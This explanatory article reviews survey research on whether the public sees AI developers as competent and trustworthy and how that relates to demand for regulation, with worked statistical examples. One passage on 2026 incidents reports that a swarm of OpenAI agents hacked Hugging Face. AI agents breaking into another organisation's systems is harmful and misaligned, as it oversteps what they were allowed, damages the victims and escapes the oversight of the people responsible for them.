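# Public belief in AI developers' competence and support for regulation

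## What does it mean to think a developer is competent?

Pollsters ask the public whether artificial intelligence (AI) developers are skilled and honest, and whether governments should control what they do. Researchers study how the answers are related. A hospital pharmacist who uses a chatbot every day might think the engineers behind it are brilliant and also want government inspectors to test the company's next model before it goes on sale. She might see no conflict between these views, just as she can admire a drug company's chemists and want a medicines regulator to check their work.

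Her opinion of the engineers is roughly *perceived competence*, the belief that a developer has the skill and knowledge to make a technology work safely. Her wish for inspectors is *demand for oversight*, or support for outside control of developers, from safety standards to slowdowns and bans. Whether a higher opinion of the engineers makes her want inspectors less, as seems natural to expect, depends a good deal on what else she thinks about the company.

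### Skill and the other grounds of trust

In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, based on the expectation that the party will do something that matters to you, whether or not you can monitor or control it. Beliefs about the other party are the grounds for this willingness. Earlier writers had proposed as many as ten such grounds, and Mayer and colleagues argued that three of them account for most of what makes a party trustworthy.

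- **Ability** is the set of skills that lets a party have influence within some specific domain.
- **Benevolence** is the extent to which the party wants to do good to the person trusting it, apart from any profit motive.
- **Integrity** means that the party sticks to principles which the person trusting it finds acceptable. A firm that pursued profit at all costs, and never wavered, would be consistent but would still fail this test for most people.

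The word "specific" in the definition of ability matters a lot for AI. Mayer and colleagues describe an employee whom colleagues trust to do technical analysis but not to meet an important customer. Similarly, the pharmacist may think the engineers are superb at making a chatbot more capable but not know whether they are any good at keeping it from doing harm. If a pollster asks her whether AI developers are "skilled", she will probably say yes, and her answer may have nothing to do with safety.

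A person can also have some of the three grounds for trust and lack others. Mayer and colleagues imagine an employee choosing a mentor. A mentor who knows the company well and is scrupulously honest, but has no attachment to the employee, might use the employee's admission of a mistake to serve the company. A kind mentor who does not know how the company works could ruin the employee's career by telling the wrong person about the mistake. A serious lack of any one ground can therefore undermine trust, but Mayer and colleagues do not treat all three as strict requirements. They accept that people can trust on weaker grounds, partly because people differ in their general propensity to trust.

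Mayer and colleagues built this model for two particular parties inside an organisation, and a member of the public has no such relationship with an AI company. Benevolence therefore has to mean something looser here, and in practice it becomes hard to separate from honesty. So it makes sense to treat benevolence and integrity together as *perceived good faith*, the belief that a developer is honest and cares about the public's interests. Tang, Wei and Ren (2026) make much the same distinction in their review of research on risk, *Acceptable risk as a psychological judgment*. They point out that people may think an institution is technically capable but doubt its motives, or think it means well but doubt that it can control the hazard.

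### Trust and confidence

Risk researchers have a second scheme, which distinguishes beliefs by their source. Siegrist, Earle and Gutscher (2003), in *Test of a Trust and Confidence Model*, proposed that people come to cooperate with whoever manages a hazard by two separate routes. People trust a manager whose values seem similar to their own, because they expect it to act as they would, and they gain confidence in one that has performed well so far. Trust and confidence each make people more willing to cooperate, which in this study meant accepting things like electromagnetic fields in the neighbourhood.

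The data came from a 2002 telephone survey of 1,313 Swiss residents. Siegrist and colleagues fitted a structural equation model, a set of linked equations estimated together, and found that both trust and confidence influenced cooperation. The model fit the data very well "after minor modifications". This is reasonable support, but because the researchers adjusted the model to fit these answers, it still needs to be tested on new ones.

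Twyman, Harvey and Harries (2008), in *Trust in motives, trust in competence*, restate the scheme more plainly, calling the route through values "trust in motives" and the route through performance "trust in competence". Trust in competence then corresponds fairly well to ability, and trust in motives to benevolence and integrity, but the match is imperfect. The pharmacist could believe that a chief executive is entirely sincere in thinking AI should advance as fast as possible, and still disagree with him completely. She would then credit him with honesty but withhold trust in the Swiss model's sense, because he would not act as she would.

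Judging a developer by its product's performance raises a further difficulty for AI. The pharmacist can base her confidence on months of experience with the chatbot's answers about drug interactions, but she has no such record for a model that the company has not yet built, or for a kind of harm that has not yet happened. She could reasonably be unsure whether her confidence in today's product carries over to these cases.

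The meaning of "confidence" also varies. In the Swiss model it means a belief about performance, but pollsters use the word more loosely. The Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports how many Americans lack confidence in US companies "to develop and use AI responsibly", and acting responsibly depends on motives at least as much as skill. Scholars are not much more consistent. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) reviewed 25 works on public attitudes to risk analysis for its *Technical assistance in the field of risk communication* and found no consistent definition of either trust or confidence.

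### Whose competence?

The pharmacist admires engineers. She might think less of the company that employs them, and even less of its leaders, who can release a product over the engineers' objections. She also has opinions about the chatbot and about the regulator that would carry out inspections. These are opinions about five different things, but survey measures often blend them.

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) has an index of trust in the AI industry that averages three answers on a scale from 1 to 7: how far the respondent trusts AI companies, whether the creators of large language models (the systems behind chatbots) put safety over profits, and whether an AI's creators can control all its current and future versions. For the last two, "no" counts as 1, "not sure" as 4 and "yes" as 7. Suppose one respondent rates her trust in companies at 4, and thinks that the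 creators can control their AI but don't put safety over profits. Her score is (4 + 1 + 7) ÷ 3 = 4. Another respondent also rates his trust at 4, but thinks that the creators put safety first and can't control their AI. He scores 4 as well, although the two disagree about both the creators' motives and their competence. The index can still be a reasonable measure of general trust in AI companies, but nobody can use the total to isolate the effect of perceived competence.

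Other researchers have applied the language of ability, benevolence and integrity to the technology itself. In *From tools to thieves* (2025), respondents rated AI's "ability" by agreeing or disagreeing that it will produce accurate output, its "benevolence" by whether it will have a positive effect on most people, and its "integrity" by whether it will be safe and secure to use. Software can have a positive effect on people whatever its makers intend, so a high "benevolence" rating here is a forecast about results and little evidence of anyone's good faith. *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (2026) also began with items on competence, benevolence and integrity, and added emotional responsiveness and transparency. In a pilot with 127 usable responses, a statistical check on which answers rose and fell together pointed to three clusters rather than the researchers'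 five provisional headings, so respondents may not make the same distinctions as researchers.

People's trust depends on which aspect of AI or which institution they have in mind. The University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), a survey of 48,340 people in 47 countries, found that people trusted AI's technical ability to give useful output more than its safety, security and ethical use. Respondents had high confidence in universities and healthcare institutions to develop and use AI in the public interest, and generally less in governments. In advanced economies, they had lower confidence in big technology companies.

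Surveys often ask different questions about different institutions, so the results need to be compared with care. Pew found in February 2026 that 59% of US adults had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and that 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it effectively. This difference is not good evidence that Americans trust companies more than government, because the question about companies is mainly about conduct and the question about government is mainly about competence.

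A study of flood risk gives a reason to measure trust in different groups separately. In *Trust and the communication of flood risks*, people with more trust in their local government saw less flood risk to their municipality (a coefficient of −0.41), while people with more trust in emergency volunteers saw slightly more (0.16). An overall score for "trust in those who deal with floods" would have mixed these two opposite relationships.

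### Worrying, accepting and wanting rules

Demand for oversight also differs from perceived risk and acceptance. *Perceived risk* is how likely and how serious a person thinks the harms of a technology are. *Acceptance* is willingness to see the technology built, sold or used. A person's position on any one of the three is a poor guide to her position on the others. Tang and colleagues note that people may trust the experts and still object to the way a burden falls on them. The pharmacist could think an accident unlikely and still want inspections because she believes a private company should not decide alone what risks her patients face.

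She would score high on both acceptance of AI and demand for oversight. On a scale of 1 to 5, she might give 5 to both "I am happy to use AI at work" and "the government should test AI models before release". Many people are like her. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,320 US adults in June and July, 63% of heavy AI users thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, compared with 71% of people who had not used AI in the past month. Only 6% of the heavy users thought it had done too much. Across countries in the Melbourne and KPMG survey, a majority accepted the use of AI at least to some degree and 70% thought regulation necessary, so roughly a fifth or more of respondents must have held both views.

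Rules can make a technology more acceptable to people, so supporting rules does not necessarily mean opposing the technology. Mayer and colleagues observed that people will cooperate with someone they do not trust if an outside control would punish deceit. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), an AI Policy Institute survey of 1,007 likely US voters from an online opt-in panel, included questions about local data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI. Voters preferred having no data centre to having one without AI-specific rules by 57% to 21%. When the data centre came with safety, security and job protections, 47% would allow it and 38% would not.

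"Support for regulation" also covers very different things. At its vaguest, it means agreeing that AI needs rules of some kind. Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, report a Gallup survey in which 97% of US adults said that AI safety and security should be subject to rules. About 80% wanted to maintain such rules even if AI developed more slowly as a result. Only 54% said that the US government should create the rules for companies, and 53% said that companies should work together on a shared set, though respondents could evidently favour both. Someone who agrees that AI needs rules may therefore be thinking partly of *self-regulation*, meaning rules that companies set and enforce on themselves.

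Support for stricter measures depends heavily on the alternative. Voters polled by the AI Policy Institute preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, and a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's to no regulation by 63% to 17%. When the choice was between the ban and the standards, 21% chose the ban and 66% chose the standards. *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, reports that 64% of US adults wanted an "immediate pause" and 73% wanted slow, heavily regulated development. Some of the 64% would probably settle for strict standards, but it's hard to know how many when a poll reports support for a pause on its own.

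### Reading the statistics

Most of the evidence on how these beliefs relate comes from surveys, and researchers usually report it as *standardised coefficients*. A standard deviation measures how spread out people's answers are, and a standardised coefficient is the number of standard deviations by which an outcome differs when a predictor is one standard deviation higher and the other measured factors are equal. Suppose a study found a coefficient of −0.20 between perceived competence and demand for oversight. Someone whose opinion of developers' skill was one standard deviation above average would then, on average, be a fifth of a standard deviation lower in her demand for oversight than a similar person with an average opinion. If demand follows a bell curve, that is the difference between the 50th percentile and about the 42nd. She could easily still want strict rules, especially if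 nearly everyone in the population does.

The link between two beliefs can change when a study accounts for other measured factors. *Salient Value Similarity, Social Trust, and Risk/Benefit Perception* surveyed students at the University of Zürich about pesticides, nuclear power and artificial sweetener. Students who saw more risk in a technology tended to see less benefit. That link was weaker when the researchers compared students with equal trust in the people and institutions behind the technology. Part of the link may have come from trust, which was related to both perceptions.

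*Mediation* occurs when one belief affects an outcome by changing another belief. Suppose that an increase of one standard deviation in trust lowers perceived risk by 0.5 standard deviations, and that each standard deviation of perceived risk raises demand for oversight by 0.4. Then trust changes demand by −0.5 × 0.4 = −0.20 along this path. A researcher who controls for perceived risk excludes this path from the estimate and might misleadingly report that trust has no effect. Leaving out the control can also mislead, because if trust raised demand by 0.20 in some other way, the two effects would cancel and the overall coefficient would be zero.

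This arithmetic doesn't show what causes what. If people who think developers are competent want less regulation, that belief may have reduced their support for it. Or they may have already disliked regulation and come to think well of the companies as a result. Some people are also more trusting than others, which could raise their ratings of developers and lower their worries without either affecting the other. In *Trust and Risk Perception*, a review of the field, Siegrist (2021) concluded that most studies are surveys, which provide little evidence about causality, and that trust may be a consequence of people's attitudes to a technology. Research on genetically modified food examines this possibility directly. Siegrist called for more experiments. A researcher can, for example, tell a randomly chosen half of the participants that a developer has an excellent technical record and tell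 the other half nothing. If the groups then differ in how much oversight they want by more than chance would produce, the description caused the difference, at least for those participants and in the short run.

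## How skilled and how trustworthy do people think AI developers are?

Americans seem to believe that AI developers are skilled, at least those who are scientists, and this belief could weaken support for regulation. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) asked US adults to judge AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general on the same 13 points, including competence and trustworthiness. Most surveys about AI combine those two judgments in one question, so this study is the best source for separating them.

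The respondents belonged to a probability panel, meaning a survey company picked its members at random instead of letting volunteers sign up. They rated climate scientists in November 2023 (1,538 respondents), and the other two groups in February 2024 (1,555) and February 2025 (1,716). Scores run from 1 to 5. Walter and colleagues reversed the scale for unflattering statements, such as that scientists cut corners to get grants, so a high score always means a favorable view of the scientists.

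| Point | AI scientists, 2025 | Scientists in general, 2025 | Gap between them | Climate scientists, 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Are competent | 3.65 | 3.91 | 0.26 | 3.83 |
| Are trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.56 | 0.59 | 3.62 |
| Share my values | 2.67 | 3.19 | 0.52 | 3.31 |
| Do not feel superior to others | 2.70 | 2.75 | 0.05 | 3.05 |
| Do not create unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.85 | 0.52 | 2.99 |
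| Do not cut corners | 2.80 | 2.91 | 0.11 | 3.12 |
| Give unbiased conclusions in their area | 2.79 | 3.24 | 0.45 | 3.31 |
| Overcome their biases | 2.77 | 3.19 | 0.42 | 3.08 |
| Benefit the country | 3.37 | 3.87 | 0.50 | 3.50 |
| Benefit people like me | 3.34 | 3.88 | 0.54 | 3.29 |
| Catch mistakes | 3.22 | 3.37 | 0.15 | 3.22 |
| Take responsibility for mistakes | 2.85 | 2.96 | 0.11 | 2.90 |
| Act to prevent fraud | 3.11 | 3.17 | 0.06 | 3.19 |

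AI scientists score well above the midpoint of 3 for competence, only 0.26 points below scientists in general. For trustworthiness, they score almost exactly at the midpoint, and the gap is more than twice as large, at 0.59 points. Compared with climate scientists, they score 0.18 points lower for competence and 0.65 lower for trustworthiness, an even bigger difference between the two measures. The typical sampling error of each average is only about 0.03 or 0.04 points, so chance is very unlikely to explain why the trustworthiness gaps are larger than the competence gaps.

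People tend to rate scientists of any kind as more competent than trustworthy, though. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *ASAPH W28 Compare Perceptions of Scientists Working on Vaccines to other Scientists* (2026) reports that in February 2026, 67% of respondents from the same panel agreed that scientists are competent, 55% that they are trustworthy and 34% that they share the respondent's values. The gap between competence and trustworthiness is larger for AI scientists. In 2025 their competence score was 0.68 points above their trustworthiness score, compared with 0.35 points for scientists in general.

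### What are people doubting?

People seem to doubt where AI scientists' work is heading, and whose interests it serves, more than they doubt the scientists' personal honesty. AI scientists scored low for trustworthiness, but they did only slightly worse than other scientists on cutting corners, feeling superior and dealing with fraud. They did much worse on sharing the respondent's values, being unbiased, bringing benefits and avoiding unintended consequences.

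The lowest score, 2.33, was for unintended consequences. The statement about scientists in general was that science "creates unintended consequences and replaces older problems with new ones". Walter and colleagues group it under prudence, but a person could agree with the equivalent statement about AI for two reasons. She might think that AI scientists foresee the problems and continue anyway, which is a doubt about good faith, or that they can't predict what their systems will do, which is a doubt about competence.

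So the 3.65 rating probably overstates people's confidence that AI scientists can prevent harm. Respondents rated how "competent" the scientists were without being told at what, and some, like the pharmacist, may have been thinking only of how capable the chatbots are.

The average trustworthiness score of 2.97 is also ambiguous, because it could reflect a public split between trust and distrust or many people with no opinion. In the February 2026 results for scientists in general, 34% neither agreed nor disagreed that scientists are trustworthy, and 48% answered the same way about shared values. Many people may be similarly undecided about AI scientists.

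Political ideology accounted for about 2% of the variation in ratings of AI scientists. Averaged across all items, the difference between liberals' and conservatives' ratings of AI scientists was 0.28 points. Liberals rated scientists in general 0.85 points higher than conservatives did in 2025, and climate scientists 1.32 points higher in 2023. AI "has not been politicized in the U.S., at least not yet", Walter says in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General*. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) also found that AI is not a polarised issue, although respondents' trust in scientists to keep the public's interests in mind varied by party.

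Walter and colleagues also looked at whether these perceptions predicted support for federal funding of AI research. They combined competence, trustworthiness and shared values into a single credibility score, which had a standardised coefficient of 0.16 in 2025, compared with 0.31 for expected benefit. People who find AI scientists credible are somewhat more likely to support funding their work, but the combined score doesn't separate out the effect of belief in their skill. Supporting funding is a form of acceptance, so it is weak evidence about whether people want oversight.

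### Companies and their leaders

The phrase "AI scientists" may have raised developers' ratings. Respondents could have pictured a university laboratory, and scientists don't usually decide when a company's product goes on sale. Pollsters more often ask about companies and their leaders, and both get poor ratings.

The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) interviewed US adults in late September and found that 3% had a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies, 21% had some, 29% had not so much, and 45% had none at all. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 27% trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly. The Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026) found that 8% had a great deal or quite a bit of confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and another 25% had some.

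Pew's figure for companies (33%) and Quinnipiac's for their leaders (24%) can't be compared directly to show that Americans trust companies more, because the polls used different answer scales. "Some" was the middle of five levels of confidence at Pew, but the second highest of four at Quinnipiac. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five surveys of attitudes to AI and found that many people take a middle answer when they can. The polls also asked about different groups. Gallup's "businesses" include any bank or supermarket that uses AI, so its figure is only a rough rating of developers.

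All three questions are mainly about conduct, so people who gave negative answers may still have quite a high opinion of developers' skill. The ratings of AI scientists give some reason to think that many people consider developers skilled but don't trust them to behave well.

AI companies do better when people compare them with other institutions. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) gives net scores, which are the share of Americans who trust an institution to use AI responsibly minus the share who don't. AI companies scored −14, compared with −18 for large technology companies, −22 for news organisations and −23 for social media. Only the respondents themselves, their families and their friends had positive scores.

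There is less evidence from outside the United States, and most of it measures general liking. *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (Hale, 2026) reports that three in five Britons are not fans of the AI giants. YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* reports that tobacco and gambling firms are far more unpopular. Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?* (2026) describes surveys in Europe and America in which people distrusted technology executives as well as AI. Britons might dislike AI firms because they think the firms are incompetent, greedy or too powerful, and favourability ratings don't separate these reasons.

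### People who trust the leaders and still want standards

The Quinnipiac poll also gives a first indication of whether people can both trust AI developers and want oversight. It found that 86% of adults supported requiring AI developers to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development, while 9% opposed it. It also found that 91% considered guardrails for AI systems very or somewhat important.

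Quinnipiac's published summary doesn't break these answers down by trust in the leaders, but the totals imply a minimum overlap. Some or a lot of trust was reported by 24% of respondents, and 86% supported mandatory standards. Even if all of the other 76% supported standards, the remaining 10 percentage points of support must have come from people who trust the leaders. That is 10 of the 24 points, so at least about four in ten of the people with trust backed mandatory standards. For guardrails, which 91% supported, the minimum is 15 of the 24 points, or more than six in ten.

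Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) gives the poll's margin of error as 3.5 points. If the true figures for trust and for standards were both that much lower, the minimum for standards would still be 3 points, down from 10.

These are minimums, and the real overlap is probably larger. If trust in the leaders had no bearing on support for standards, 86% of the people who trust them would support standards, or about 21 of the 24 points. But if the minimum were exactly right, about 42% of the people who trust the leaders would support standards, compared with 100% of everyone else. The figures show that some people trust the leaders and still support oversight, but not whether trust reduces that support.

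The minimum overlap also becomes uninformative for measures with less support. In the same poll, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. These total 77%, so the minimum overlap with trust in the leaders is one percentage point. Based on these totals alone, nearly everyone who trusts the leaders could oppose a slowdown.

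### Useful products and doubtful companies

A few surveys come closer to separating technical ability from responsible conduct, but they cover AI itself rather than its developers. In one, by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, people trusted AI's technical ability more than its safety.

Pew's survey from February 2026 found a similar contrast among the 2,502 respondents who did not use chatbots. 45% said a major reason for not using them was that they didn't trust chatbots to give accurate information, while 54% cited concern about how their personal information would be used. Accuracy is a matter of ability, but the use of personal data depends largely on what a company chooses to do. The difference is modest, and more respondents (60%) cited lack of interest as a major reason than either concern.

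A good product does not seem to be enough to create confidence in its maker. Of the 2,605 chatbot users in the survey, 61% thought that chatbots made them more productive and 9% thought chatbots made them less productive. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 49% of US adults now use chatbots, compared with 33% who had ever used one in 2024, though the question changed slightly between the two surveys. Yet the share of people with at least some confidence in companies hardly changed, from 32% in August 2024 to 33% in February 2026.

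Gallup found that fewer Americans now think AI performs worse than people at driving a car (down seven points since 2023), giving financial advice (down six) or giving medical advice (down five). Trust in businesses to use AI responsibly rose from 21% in 2023 to 27% in 2026, so opinions of AI's ability and of the businesses using it may have improved together. But trust had been higher in 2025, at 31%, and it has since fallen most among adults under 30, from 30% to 20%. This group is familiar with the technology, and its trust may have fallen because of worries about jobs. The share of under-30s who expect AI to reduce employment rose from 62% to 75% in the same year. Young people who fear that a company will replace them with AI are, if anything, assuming that its engineers are good at their work.

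### Did the incidents of 2026 change people's minds?

In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI programs that carry out tasks on their own, hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Claims Journal describes the hack as part of a spate of security breaches, after which Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, promised to slow development of the most advanced models. The hack gave the public a fairly direct reason to doubt OpenAI's competence, so one might expect ratings of developers to have fallen.

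The surveys can't confirm this. Pew interviewed people in February and Gallup from 4 to 11 May, so the drop in trust that Gallup found cannot be a reaction to the July hack. Quinnipiac interviewed people after the hack, but it asked a different question about a different group.

Some pollsters did repeat questions about AI in general. The Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed 1,241 people in February or March and again in June or July. Across the two full surveys, the share who thought government had done too little to regulate AI rose from 65% to 68%, and the share who expected AI to have a negative impact on the country fell from 42% to 39%. Neither change was statistically significant. Opposition to new data centres in the respondents' own areas rose from 49% to 61% over the same months, so the surveys could detect a real shift in opinion. But the fieldwork ended on 19 July, too early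 to capture much of the reaction to that month's events.

Later polls differ on whether opinion of AI is worsening. International Business Times' *Americans Are Growing More Worried About AI* (2026) reports a September Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 39% thought AI was having a negative impact on society, the highest figure since the pollster began asking in March, though only three points above August. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives was 55% in March and 53% in September. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) reports that Americans' views improved, from 42% favourable and 51% unfavourable in September to 46% and 45% by the first days of October.

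These changes are too small and inconsistent to show a collapse in the public's opinion of AI, and they are even weaker evidence of what people think of its developers. Someone could easily keep the same opinion of chatbots while losing faith in the people who run OpenAI. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, which covered companies directly, 73% of adults were worried that AI firms had not done enough to prevent serious harm. But this result doesn't show whether they thought the firms didn't care about preventing harm or didn't know how.

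### The missing question

Walter and colleagues' data on how people rate AI scientists end in February 2025. The ratings had barely changed over the previous year. The competence score rose from 3.55 to 3.65, the trustworthiness score went from 2.99 to 2.97, and the overall rating did not change significantly. The Annenberg panel's published comparison for February 2026 covers vaccine scientists instead, so the best measure of how competent people think AI scientists are is now almost two years old, and a lot has happened in AI since then.

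Ratings of scientists in general, the benchmark for AI scientists, have also changed. Between February 2023 and February 2026, the share of panel members who call scientists in general competent fell from 77% to 67%, and the share who call them trustworthy fell from 67% to 55%. In 2024, the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Annenberg Survey Finds Public Perceptions of Scientists’ Credibility Slips* reported the start of this decline. AI scientists would therefore compare more favorably with scientists in general even if their own ratings had stayed the same.

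Few surveys ask about the companies' competence. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* is a partial exception, since it asks whether creators can control their AI. A survey could separate competence from trustworthiness more cleanly by asking the same respondents about two statements, such as "AI companies know how to prevent their systems from causing serious harm" and "AI companies would delay a profitable product if they thought it was unsafe".

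On average, the public rates AI scientists' competence (3.65) above their trustworthiness (2.97), but these averages don't show how many people think AI scientists are skilled and can't be trusted. To show that, researchers would also need to publish how individuals answered both questions. For scientists in general, the February 2026 percentages give a range. Since 67% called them competent and 55% called them trustworthy, between 12% and 45% called them competent without calling them trustworthy.

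## Why might belief in competence lower the demand for oversight, or raise it?

Suppose the pharmacist reads about an AI company's safety work and comes away with a higher opinion of its engineers. She might see less need for government inspectors, because an accident seems less likely. She might see more need for them, because she has realised how much harm such capable people could do if their employer had bad intentions. Or she might want inspectors as much as before. Researchers have offered reasons to expect each reaction, and different people could easily react differently.

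### Fewer accidents

The simplest argument that belief in competence lowers demand for oversight is that skilled people make fewer mistakes. People who think developers can find dangerous faults before releasing a model will expect fewer accidents, so outside checks will seem less worthwhile. If this explanation is right, people who rate developers as more competent should want less oversight, and most of that difference should disappear when researchers compare people who perceive the same level of risk.

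Much of the research on new technologies assumes a similar chain of effects. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *The Effects of Epistemic Trust and Social Trust on Public Acceptance*, describe a model that Siegrist proposed for gene technology, in which trust lowers perceived risk and raises perceived benefit, and people accept or reject the technology based on both. Because the model explains acceptance, applying it to regulation requires assuming that people who accept AI want fewer rules for it, but most heavy users of AI think the government has done too little.

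Developers' skill also mainly changes the probability of an accident, which may not be what people care about most. Sjöberg (2002), in *Perceived information technology risks and attitudes*, argues that the severity of the consequences is the most important aspect of a risk, and that the exact probability matters much less once it exceeds a fairly low threshold. Someone who fears an AI catastrophe might therefore want the same inspections whether she thinks the probability is 10% or 4%.

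### Distrust of business

*Regulation and Distrust*, an economics paper by Aghion, Algan and colleagues (2010), found that countries where people trust each other less tend to regulate business more. Distrust accounted for about a third of the variation between countries in how many steps it takes to open a business legally. This is puzzling because governments in low-trust countries are often corrupt, so one might expect people there to want less government.

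They explain this with a model in which some people are "civic" and others are not. An uncivic person who runs a business harms everyone else, for example by polluting or selling dangerous goods. The officials who license businesses come from the same population, and the uncivic ones take bribes.

Aghion and colleagues sum up the worst case, in which everyone is uncivic, as follows: "Government is bad, but business is worse." Owners earn between 0 and 1 units from a business, or 0.5 on average. Suppose that if everyone ran a business, each person would lose 1.5 units from the resulting harm. Without regulation, the average person would then have a net loss of 1. Under corrupt licensing, officials demand a bribe of 0.5, so only the half of owners who would earn more than that go ahead. Average earnings across the population fall to 0.375 and the harm falls to 0.75, for a net loss of 0.375.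 Even corrupt regulation therefore leaves people better off than none, although a complete ban on private business would be better still, with a loss of zero.

In this model, a business's skill does not reassure people, because more productive businesses are just as harmful as less productive ones, and the most productive owners are the ones who bribe their way past officials. Applied to AI, the model implies that admiration for a developer's engineers should not change people's demand for oversight unless it also improves their opinion of the developer's conduct.

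Surveys support the link between distrust and wanting more government, but the differences are modest. People with no confidence at all in major companies scored about 0.2 points higher on a 10-point scale measuring support for government taking more responsibility for providing for people. Having no confidence in civil servants made no significant difference to that answer. In post-communist countries, people who distrusted the government were about three percentage points more likely to say that a planned economy may sometimes be preferable to a market. This fits the idea that people can want state control while doubting the state. But these questions are all about the economy in general, and a person's views on central planning may be a poor guide to whether she wants safety tests for AI.

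Pitlik and Kouba (2014), in *Does social distrust always lead to a stronger support for government intervention?*, questioned whether distrust raises support for intervention, because people who distrust strangers tend to distrust officials too, which should make them less keen on government. They found no overall link between trusting strangers and supporting government intervention in the economy in answers from more than 100,000 people in 37 developed countries. Pitlik and Rode (2019), in *Radical Distrust*, later found that trusting people hold more moderate views on intervention, so strong opinions for and against it among distrustful people may partly cancel out.

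People with more confidence in the state than in companies were more supportive of intervention. On a scale from 0 to 1, someone with full confidence in the state and none in companies scored about 0.07 higher than someone with equal confidence in both. Pitlik and Kouba conclude that general distrust leads people to want intervention only if they trust companies less than the state.

Their estimates don't quite support that wording. Among people who trusted the state much more than companies, those who distrusted strangers wanted slightly less intervention than those who trusted them. In *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang and Dafoe (2020) offer the simpler explanation that people prefer government regulation if they trust the government more than major companies. Even this may overstate the role of trust in government. When Pitlik and Kouba entered the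 two kinds of confidence separately, confidence in companies had a standardised coefficient of −0.12 and confidence in the state only 0.02. Czeglédi, an economist at the University of Debrecen, also argues that the two have unequal effects, and suggests that people have a biased view of what government intervention costs society.

Belief in developers' skill may matter when people compare developers with government. If the pharmacist thinks the company's engineers understand AI and the government's inspectors don't, she may doubt that inspections would achieve anything. Her high opinion of the engineers would then weaken her demand for oversight, even if she still expected accidents.

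In Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults, 41% had at least a fair amount of confidence in technology companies to manage AI in the public's interest, and 26% had as much in the federal government. Yet 82% agreed that AI or robots require careful management. If people wanted government control only when they trusted government more than companies, many of these respondents should have opposed it. But the question didn't say who would do the managing, so the survey doesn't settle whether people make this comparison.

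### Competent but cold

Seeing AI developers as skilled could also increase people's worries, because skilled developers seem more powerful. In *A Model of (Often Mixed) Stereotype Content* (2002), the social psychologist Susan Fiske and her colleagues found that people judge social groups largely on warmth (whether their intentions are good) and competence (whether they can act on them). People tend to regard groups they see as competent but cold, such as the rich, with envy and wary respect. The wariness makes sense because a skilled opponent is more dangerous.

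AI scientists come fairly close to this description, since respondents rate them high on competence and low on shared values. But Fiske and her colleagues studied feelings about social groups, and wariness may not lead people to want regulation. If it does, a higher opinion of developers' skill should raise demand for oversight among people who doubt developers' motives and lower it among people who don't.

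These invented numbers illustrate how this could happen. Suppose that an AI accident would do 100 units of harm, and that a developer's skill cuts the chance of an accident from 10% to 4%. Suppose also that skill raises the harm the developer would do by behaving badly from 30 units to 100. The table gives the total expected harm as estimated by someone who thinks bad conduct unlikely (a 2% chance) and by someone who thinks it fairly likely (20%).

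| | 2% chance of bad conduct | 20% chance of bad conduct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Less skilled developer | 10 + 0.6 = 10.6 | 10 + 6 = 16 |
| More skilled developer | 4 + 2 = 6 | 4 + 20 = 24 |

If demand for oversight follows expected harm, believing that a developer is more skilled lowers demand among people who trust its intentions and raises it among people who doubt them. For a trusting person, who sees a 2% chance of bad conduct, greater skill reduces expected harm from 10.6 units to 6. For a doubtful person, who sees a 20% chance, it increases expected harm from 16 units to 24. Greater skill makes no difference to expected harm when the chance of bad conduct is about 8.6%. Good faith also matters more when the developer is more skilled, because going from a 2% to a 20% chance of bad conduct adds 18 units of expected harm, compared with 5.4 for the less skilled developer.

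A survey could easily miss these opposing effects. If 63% of people thought like the trusting person and 37% like the doubtful one, the average effect of perceived competence on expected harm would be almost zero. A researcher who looked only at the average would conclude that perceived competence doesn't matter, even though it affected how much harm each person expected.

The result depends on the assumption that skill makes misconduct more harmful, but that depends on the kind of misconduct people have in mind. If a company skips safety tests to beat a rival, good engineers probably reduce the danger, because the product will have fewer faults to begin with. But they increase the danger if the company wants to use AI to manipulate voters. People who mainly expect carelessness may therefore find skill reassuring even in a company they distrust.

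### What happened in China

*Beyond Risk Reduction* (Ding, Wu and Wang, 2026) provides the best available test of whether perceived competence makes AI seem riskier. It uses a Chinese survey conducted face to face in late 2024 and early 2025. The main analysis covers 6,617 of the 10,294 valid responses, excluding people who answered "do not know" to key questions. Respondents rated automated technology in general on competence, benevolence and integrity, and on "trusting stance", a general readiness to engage with it. Competence scored highest, as it did in Americans' ratings of AI scientists.

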